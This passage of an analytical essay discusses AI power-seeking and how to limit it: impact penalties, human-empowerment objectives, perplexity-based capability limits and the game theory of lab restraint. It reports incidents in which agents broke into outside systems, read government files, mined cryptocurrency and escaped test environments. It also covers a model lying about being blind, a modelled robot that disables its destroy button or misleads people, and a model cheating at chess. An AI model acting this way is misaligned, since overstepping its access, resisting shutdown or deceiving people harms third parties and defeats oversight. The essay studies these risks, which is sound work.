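| ROME | On opening the outside connection | When mining took processors from training | On opening the connection or starting to mine |

The Hugging Face incident is the best case for penalizing gains in capability. Agents that can share what they learn can each achieve more, so the penalty could have applied about two months before the break-in. But the tests also required the agents to break into practice targets, and each success gave them new access. A penalty strong enough to keep them inside the test environment could also have stopped them from doing the tests. The designers could exempt gains made inside the environment, but the formula would then have to account for whether a gain was authorized.

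The written rule draws that line directly. Under root-level text in both versions of the Spec, the model must also treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test, so suspecting an evaluation would not have excused its actions. However, OpenAI wrote the 2025 version for the models behind its products, and the main model in this incident was for internal research. OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it was not using them where the most capable model was running.

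In the Medicare case, a penalty on losses would probably have been zero, because reading a file destroys nothing. A broader penalty on harm could include breaches of confidentiality, but its designer would have to decide how heavily to penalize a breach that involves no patient's record. A penalty on gains might have been almost as weak. If the files raised one of ten auxiliary values from 10 to 10.5 and left the rest unchanged, AUP without scaling would deduct only 0.05 points at λ = 0.1. The agent had gained little power, but it had crossed a boundary that the government had a right to enforce, and only the written rule treats that as decisive.

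ROME's mining shows a different weakness in a penalty on gains. The agent could already use the processors, so mining on them did not increase its computing power. The cryptocurrency would raise the agent's attainable utility only if the agent could later spend it. The outside connection is a clearer gain, particularly if it made the agent harder to supervise. A penalty on harm could have covered the mining if the objective counted lost processor time as a harm. The rule can be applied without calculating gain or harm, because nobody had authorized the mining and the task did not require it.

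All of these safeguards depend on someone detecting the action. ROME's developers learned of the mining from a firewall, not from the scores they used in training. A developer could base a penalty on a log of new connections or unexpected processor use, much as *RLVP* based one on a list of destructive commands. This signal would be narrower than attainable utility, but a developer could actually record it.

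### Whether the incidents show power-seeking

Before these incidents became public, much of the evidence about power-seeking in language models came from staged tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were delighted when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the responses.

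Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual test for it. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In other studies, researchers wrote fictional scenarios that closed off harmless options and put pressure on the model. The results show that a model can behave badly (its capability), but not how often it would do so unprompted (its propensity).

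Their criticism extends to shutdown tests. A model told both to finish a set of problems at all costs and to allow itself to be shut down has conflicting instructions. If it sometimes follows the first, this may only show indecision. The researchers compare it to a model told to recommend one dessert but also informed that another is better, whose inconsistent answers nobody would find sinister. They accept, however, that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, compared with 8 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

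The 2026 disclosures and the ROME report partly answer this criticism, because the systems and consequences were real and neither the health research assignment nor ROME's tasks encouraged misconduct. ROME's developers were not looking for scheming and suspected the agent only after more ordinary explanations had failed. The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence that agents tend to misbehave unprompted, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had disabled some safeguards.

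But these are still anecdotes of the kind that worries Summerfield and colleagues. The accounts come largely from the developers, and none includes a comparison group or gives the rate at which agents took unauthorized access. A rate of 1 percent would call for a different response than a rate of 0.001 percent. The office-task study of unauthorized changes does give a rate, but it counted changes of all kinds, not just gains in access or resources.

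The motive also remains uncertain. OpenAI's explanation that its agents were trying to solve the tests fits a modest form of instrumental convergence, since the agents took access that was useful for the task. ROME's mining fits less well. The team calls it an "instrumental" side effect, but mining did not help with the assigned tasks, and the team identifies no other goal it served. The agent may have been trying out actions learned from its training data, with no further purpose.

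A controlled study could separate these explanations by giving agents the same task with a locked resource that is useful in some runs and useless in others. Agents would have permission to open it in only half the runs of each kind. Those that open it without permission mainly when it is useful are responding to an incentive, which a large enough penalty could outweigh. If agents do so just as often when it is useless, they may be repeating a habit. Changing the resource's value would then make little difference, and the developer would have to catch the behavior in training and correct it directly, as ROME's team tried to do.

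## Rewarding human power instead of penalizing the AI's

Penalties and written rules limit what an AI system may gain for itself, mainly to protect people's ability to run their own lives. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) makes that ability the objective. It describes an AI system, which it calls a robot, whose only task is to increase human power and spread it fairly. The robot tries to make many goals attainable and leaves people to choose among them. It does not try to learn what anyone currently wants, because people's goals change and are hard to infer.

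### Counting what a person could achieve

A goal, in this scheme, is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the factory owner has a finished rocking chair. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates p(g), the probability that the person would attain it if they tried. It then calculates

X = the sum, over possible goals g, of p(g)^ζ

power = log₂ X

Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. The exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2, gives reliable options more weight. For example, a choice between two certain outcomes gives X = 2, or 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with a different goal on each side of each coin, gives X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

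Measuring power by the goals a person can reach avoids a fault of empowerment, which counts any influence the person has, even if it doesn't help them reach a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot lets the person flip seven switches that affect none of the goals, and another lets them reach whichever goal they like. Empowerment is 9 bits with the first robot and 3.70 bits with the second. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, the person has no power with the first robot and 2 bits with the second.

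The robot also allows for people's mistakes. It assumes that a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions more often, with a parameter β for how reliably they do so. If each option on a menu leads to a different goal, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. The person then picks the option they want about 60 percent of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With twenty options, they pick the one they want 28 percent of the time, and their power falls to 0.65 bits.

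The robot accounts for social norms through people's habits and their expectations of one another. If most people expect others to drive on the right, the robot has reason to do so too, because a collision would leave people less able to pursue their goals. The robot also assumes that people plan for the worst action the robot has not ruled out. This gives it a reason to make binding promises, for example by labeling a button with what the robot will do when someone presses it.

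### Combining people's power and maximizing it softly

To score a situation, the robot combines everyone's power:

score = −(the sum, over people, of X^−ξ)^η

The parameter ξ controls the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, a person with 1 bit of power contributes 1/2 to the sum, and a person with none contributes 1. Taking away someone's last choice between two goals therefore adds 1/2. No increase in the power of another person who started with 1 bit could offset this, because it can only shrink their 1/2 toward zero.

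That protection is weaker than it sounds. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of the objective from axioms and proves that it protects a person's last bit against any gains by k others with 1 bit each if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this guarantee covers gains by only one other person, and two others could make up for the loss by rising from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each. Protecting one person against gains by a million others would take a ξ of about 20, at which the score would depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power. How equally the robot divides money also depends on how money turns into power. It splits the money equally if each unit buys the same number of extra bits, but it may give everything to one person if larger sums buy disproportionately more.

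An η above 1 discourages the robot from accepting a very bad period in exchange for a very good one, and a ζ above 1 makes it prefer dependable options to gambles. The 2026 version adds a separate parameter for aversion to uncertainty about the future.

The robot adds up discounted scores over time to get a long-term value Q for each action, which is always negative. It then chooses at random, with better actions more likely:

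chance of action a is proportional to (−Q(s, a))^−β_r

With β_r = 5, the robot picks an action worth −1 thirty-two times as often as one worth −2. Heitzig and Potham do not want it to always pick the highest-scoring action, because the formula probably misses some aspects of power and the robot might then sacrifice those aspects for a slightly higher score.

They tested the objective in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the board. Every open square is a possible goal, and the robot does not know which one the person wants. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. AUP would count picking up the key as a gain if it improved the robot's auxiliary values. Here the gain is worthwhile because it lets the person through the door. The test shows that the robot can discover a helpful sequence of steps,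 but the world contained only one person and no way for the robot to benefit at that person's expense.

### A tool that the AI can share or keep

The formula does not include the robot's own power. Acquiring a tool raises the score if people can do more as a result and lowers it if they can do less.

Suppose the factory assistant works with the owner, who can make any of four products, and a carpenter, who can make either of two. The assistant can buy a computer-controlled saw. The table assumes that everyone attains these goals with certainty, that ξ and η are both 1, and that each situation lasts. The last column gives the assistant's chance of choosing each option at β_r = 5.

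| What the assistant does | Owner's X | Carpenter's X | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the saw and shares it with both | 8 | 4 | −0.375 | 93.4% |
| Does not buy it | 4 | 2 | −0.75 | 2.9% |
| Buys it and keeps it | 4 | 2 | −0.75 | 2.9% |
| Buys it for the owner and sells one of the carpenter's tools | 16 | 1 | −1.06 | 0.5% |
| Buys it, keeps it and sells one of the carpenter's tools | 4 | 1 | −1.25 | 0.2% |

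If the assistant can use the saw in every case where it buys one, a penalty on its own gains would be about the same for all four purchases, whereas the human-power score differs between them. The fourth option could never score above −1, however many products the owner could make with the saw, so it would always be worse than not buying.

The assistant isn't penalized just for keeping the saw, but it would score higher by sharing it. Under soft choice, the assistant also has a 0.7 percent chance of taking one of the two options that harm the carpenter. Across 100 similar decisions, it has about a one in two chance of doing so at least once. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could plan as if it were more error-prone than it is and choose more strictly when it acts.

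### Large gains in people's name

Withholding power from people lowers the robot's reward only if sharing it could have helped them, so the robot may become far more powerful than they are. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens a series of boxes of switches, each controlling some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the readable ones and keeps the others, since passing them on would only delay the next box. If each box held ten switches and people could read four, after a hundred boxes they would control 400 parts of the world and the robot 600. The robot would also use the switches it kept if the next box opened only after it had done so.

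Instrumental convergence still applies to a robot rewarded for increasing human power, since money, computing power and continued operation all help it to help people. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether the robot's added power is a problem, since people gain power too. It is a problem if the robot's objective or its model of the world is slightly wrong, because the added power makes any error more damaging.

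The clearest conflict concerns shutdown. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that can disable its pause button and its destroy button. Suppose a person has an X of 100 with the robot's help, and the robot expects a 1 percent chance at each step that they will press either button. With γ = 0.99, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but always disables the destroy button. If the chance of destruction is only 0.1 percent, it leaves both working, provided the person would still have an X of at least about 92 without the robot.

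Permanently losing a useful assistant reduces what a person can do, so this behavior follows from the objective. But the behavior depends on the robot's estimate of how useful it is, and people are most likely to want to destroy a robot when they think that estimate is wrong. In the off-switch experiment, AUP penalized the agent's gain from avoiding shutdown.

### Assistants trained to give users more options

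Experiments with language models have used simpler measures. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Their method, Empower, uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of existing code is, then trains the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The idea is that predictable typing gives programmers little influence over the result, so the assistant should do it for them.

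The training data came from attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. In tests with another language model in the programmer's role, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192 percent over a baseline assistant trained without this rule for where to stop. The researchers then had 18 people try Empower and a second assistant for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. The second assistant was the same model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions.

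| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These results suggest that an assistant can be more useful by doing less. They provide little evidence about power in Heitzig and Potham's sense, because the method measures how predictable the code is, not how many goals the programmer could attain. The human study used an untrained model for comparison, so training on suggestions of similar length might have produced part of the benefit.

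Users' preferences are also a doubtful guide to whether an assistant leaves them more capable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Training an assistant for approval could therefore improve its ratings while making users less able to act for themselves.

### When helping one person disempowers another

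An assistant that increases its user's options can reduce other people's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built small gridworlds containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that can block the way. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The training did not take the bystander's empowerment into account. The table shows how often a trained assistant left the bystander less empowered than an assistant acting at random would have, with 100 random layouts in each row.

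| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants did this in several ways. One pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Part of the measured loss may therefore be a failure to help, since an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander.

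More ability did not always mean more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user. The empowerment-trained assistant had less reason to do so because its calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random. A penalty based only on ability would miss this difference because both assistants had the same abilities.

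Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment. The user-focused assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. A plain sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham's formula limits such trades, but neither experiment tested it with two people who could interfere with each other.

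### What the designers need to know about people

A penalty on the AI's own gains can work without a model of human behavior, but Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a model of which goals people might have, how well they choose, what they expect of one another and who counts as a person. It doesn't need information about anyone's actual goal, but this removes only part of the difficulty. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to what they call "wishful thinking".

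The formula counts all goals equally, so its result depends heavily on which goals are listed. An assistant that lets the owner choose among a thousand shades of varnish might add a thousand goals, while one that lets the owner close the factory adds only one. The same weakness appears in Thorstad's Dreamland, where duplicating harmless states changed the result of a theorem. Designers could give important goals more weight, but they would then have to describe what people value.

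Even with a correct model, the robot can score higher by deceiving people. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If they know what to expect of each other, one exploits the other, and their chances of reaching their goals are 1 and 1/3. If the robot convinces each that the other will not cooperate, both find it best to cooperate, and each has a 3/4 chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, the robot's score is −10 when they know what to expect and −3.6 when it has misled them. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for false beliefs about other people's behavior, which again requires knowing what people believe.

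Developers could use measures of human power more cautiously, without asking an AI to maximize them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring deployed systems by comparing how often users achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve a goal by chance. They intend this as a measurement, not a training signal. Heitzig and Potham mention giving an AI some other task and forbidding it to let long-term human power fall below its starting level. The AI would then have no reason to gain power just to empower people further, though it could still gain power for its task. The constraint might also be impossible to meet, for example if a drought would reduce people's power whatever the AI did.

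## OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence, and the problem of competition

Penalties, written rules and rewards for human power shape how a system behaves once a developer decides to build it. Developers could instead agree not to build systems above a certain level of ability until they can control them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to maximize human empowerment, which they give as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

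Under OpenAI's first principle, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could loosen them as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Under the second, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The case for a limit therefore doesn't depend on instrumental convergence or on a mistake in the system's goal.

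The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two executives do not specify the first limit, a timetable, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They say only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, calls the statement a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". The statement binds nobody, but it suggests a way to measure capability.

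### Perplexity as a yardstick

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over N tokens, of ln p(token, given the text before it)

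perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on November 22. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the test measures loss on internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when loss reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

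Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies, indicates little about what a model can do, and doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That makes it hard to choose a limit in advance.

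### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

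The main one is that it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives some of his figures comparing loss with Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

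A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its score by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so it has infinite perplexity on text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler version. For example, if the minimum allowed loss is 0.76, a model with a loss of 0.74 breaks the limit. If the developer altered the model so that one in every hundred correct tokens got 1/400 of its usual probability,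 the loss would rise by about 0.06, to 0.80, and the model would appear to comply.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A flaw in the reward can do more damage when developers use more reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Kaplan also warns that developers could use the wait to find better training methods.

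Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a limit would leave untouched. The study covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fits

capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The last term, improvement at a fixed perplexity, was 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so this term accounted for 52 percent of their progress, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the rate of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models. The true effect could be smaller, because developers facing a limit would move people and computing power into the stages it didn't cover.

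Regulators have had the same difficulty with limits on computing power. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws tied to the scale of pretraining were losing their basis as companies turned to reasoning methods. Epoch AI noted that the ability gained from a given amount of computing power depends on the kind of training.

### Measuring a model and measuring an action

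A limit on perplexity can fail in much the same way as a penalty on attainable utility. Armstrong's agent gained power through a helper without raising its own attainable utility, and OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. In both cases the measure covers one route to greater ability and misses another. According to oaoage, Kaplan would address this by combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. This resembles adding auxiliary rewards to AUP, and someone still has to choose what to include.

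But a developer's limit is easier to apply. The developer needs one number for each new model rather than one for every action the system considers, and can forecast the loss before training. People can also inspect the training data, question the staff and change the test when they find a loophole. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could read the training code and try to bring out abilities a company had hidden, and that a third party could easily build a shared dataset for comparing different companies' scores. The penalty weight λ would be harder to check, because the same λ can be strict or lenient depending on the auxiliary rewards, the baseline and the scale.

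However, a limit on the developer doesn't replace a penalty on the model. A model that meets the limit might still collect passwords, because perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, not what access it has acquired.

### When restraint is stable

Turner expected competition to discourage developers from using penalties on gains. Developers under pressure tend to cut safeguards that add cost, and gradually lowering λ until the agent is useful adds training time. He also worried about a world in which people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. Even if most developers were careful, their restraint could fail to prevent harm if one developer loosened the penalty too far or dropped it.

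Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race, where racing means dropping the penalty or breaking an agreed limit. If both hold back, each earns 10 points. If only one races, it takes 4 points of business from the other. Racing also risks an accident, and the expected harm lowers each developer's payoff by H if one races and by H + 1 if both do.

| What they do | Payoffs to A and B if H = 3 | Payoffs to A and B if H = 6 |
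|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 11 and 3 | 8 and 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 3 and 11 | 0 and 8 |
| Both race | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |

If the expected harm is 3, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 11 instead of 10 if the other holds back, and 6 instead of 3 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 6, although both could have had 10. If the harm is 6, a developer that races alone gets only 8, so neither has reason to race while the other holds back. But a developer that expects the other to race should race too, because it then gets 3 instead of 0, so restraint lasts only while each trusts the other to hold back.

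In general, shared restraint is stable if the business gained by racing alone is no more than H. Holding back is the better choice whatever the other developer does only if that gain is no more than the extra harm from a second racer, which is 1 here. Turner's worry implies that this extra harm is small, because the first defector has already done most of the damage, so restraint by one developer achieves little.

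H includes only harm that the developer suffers or cares about. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. H would be large for a company whose leaders agreed with him, and small for one that expected only to pay for some repairs.

Restraint can also be stable when developers face the same choice repeatedly. With H = 3, a developer that races gains 1 point in the first round. If the other then races too, both lose 4 points in every later round. Racing therefore brings no overall gain as long as each round counts for at least a fifth as much as the one before. But this works only if the other developer notices in time to respond. In Turner's scenario, a single defection settles the outcome, so retaliation would come too late.

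An agreement can also become less stable over time. Larsen and colleagues note that developers who stop training stronger models would still discover better methods. They call this unused progress an overhang, because a developer that broke the agreement, or stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. If the gain from racing started at 4 and grew by 0.5 points a month, restraint with H = 6 would stop being stable after four months. They suggest also limiting progress in pretraining methods, or gradually lifting the limit. Even without those changes, they think the proposal would do more good than harm, because it would provide more time and create a standard that people could improve.

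### What OpenAI's pauses cost it

OpenAI tested some of this by pausing twice in 2026. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

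The second pause followed an escape on September 20. An agent with an information-retrieval task got around weak network filtering in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI said its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. The incident was less serious than earlier ones, but the company stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It also abandoned the training run where the escape happened, even though the reward in that run already penalized such escapes. Such a penalty may not prevent misconduct while an agent is still learning from it, so a developer also needs to be willing to stop.

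Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". This supports Turner's view that safety measures put a company at a disadvantage if it adopts them alone. But this is OpenAI's own assessment, made while arguing that shared rules are needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind. Public access to ChatGPT continued, so the pause probably hurt OpenAI mostly by delaying later models. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of demand for Astra. Chips that the pause freed from training could have served some of those customers.

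The pauses show that a developer will sometimes hold back for a while after an alarming incident, even without a binding agreement, but not that it could do so for a year while its rivals continued. According to Siddiqui, Altman discussed at a staff meeting in September the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies.

Anthropic slowed down without such a trigger. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters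 report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two periods fits the payoff table, since a developer can wait longer without falling behind if its rivals must wait too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

Investors did not appear to object, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and shareholders may have welcomed the prospect of rules that would slow everyone, or thought the delay was too short to matter.

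### Shared standards and laws

A shared standard can work without punishment if each developer prefers to hold back when the others do, as with H = 6. Developers then need only a reliable way to see what the others are doing. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief. With H = 3, a standard that relies on goodwill fails, because each developer gains by breaking it even when it knows the others are complying.

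The standards in place in late 2026 were voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

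Legal penalties change the payoffs directly. With H = 3, racing alone earns 1 point more than holding back, so an expected fine of at least 1 point makes shared restraint stable. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must be at least 2 points. To make holding back the better choice even when the other developer races, the expected fine must be at least 3 points, which means a fine of at least 6 at the same detection rate. Better detection therefore allows smaller fines, but violations are harder to detect when developers can easily game the limit.

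Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open*, says that OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements, with independent assessment of the few companies that build the most capable systems. He also calls for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Critics doubt that companies asking for such rules will accept strict ones. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Lehane says that the company supported independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for slower development. A leading company has more to gain from rules that keep its competitors from catching up.

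A national law also does not bind foreign developers. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president rejected calls for such cooperation. If Chinese developers could take the lead during a pause, a law binding only American companies would put those companies in the same position as a developer that holds back alone. This argument is weaker if the pause is shorter than the American companies' lead, or if each government believes that its own systems could escape its control, because each would then expect racing to harm its own country.

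### Whether customers would reward restraint

Restraint would need less enforcement if customers preferred systems that stay within bounds, because companies would gain less business by racing. In the table with H = 3, shared restraint becomes stable once that gain falls from 4 to 3. *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls this kind of competition on safety a "race to the top" (Amodei, 2026). Lehane similarly argues that people, institutions and governments will not adopt technology they don't trust.

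Both men lead companies that would benefit if this were true, and neither claim is a measurement of what customers choose. A business has an obvious reason to avoid an assistant that might delete its files or spend its money without permission, but less reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit others. In the 2026 incidents, the agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and the Australian government, neither of which had deployed them. A customer may even prefer an assistant that gets the work done by taking access it shouldn't have, as long as someone else bears the damage. Liability for that damage would give the customer a reason to care, as would insurance that costs less for systems with tighter limits.

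Customers would also have to be able to tell which assistants are more restrained. They can see whether an assistant finishes a report and how much it costs, but not how strongly its developer penalized gains in access during training. Published audits or incident rates would help them compare. Without these, a developer could loosen the penalty, still advertise restraint, and keep customers who thought they were paying for it.
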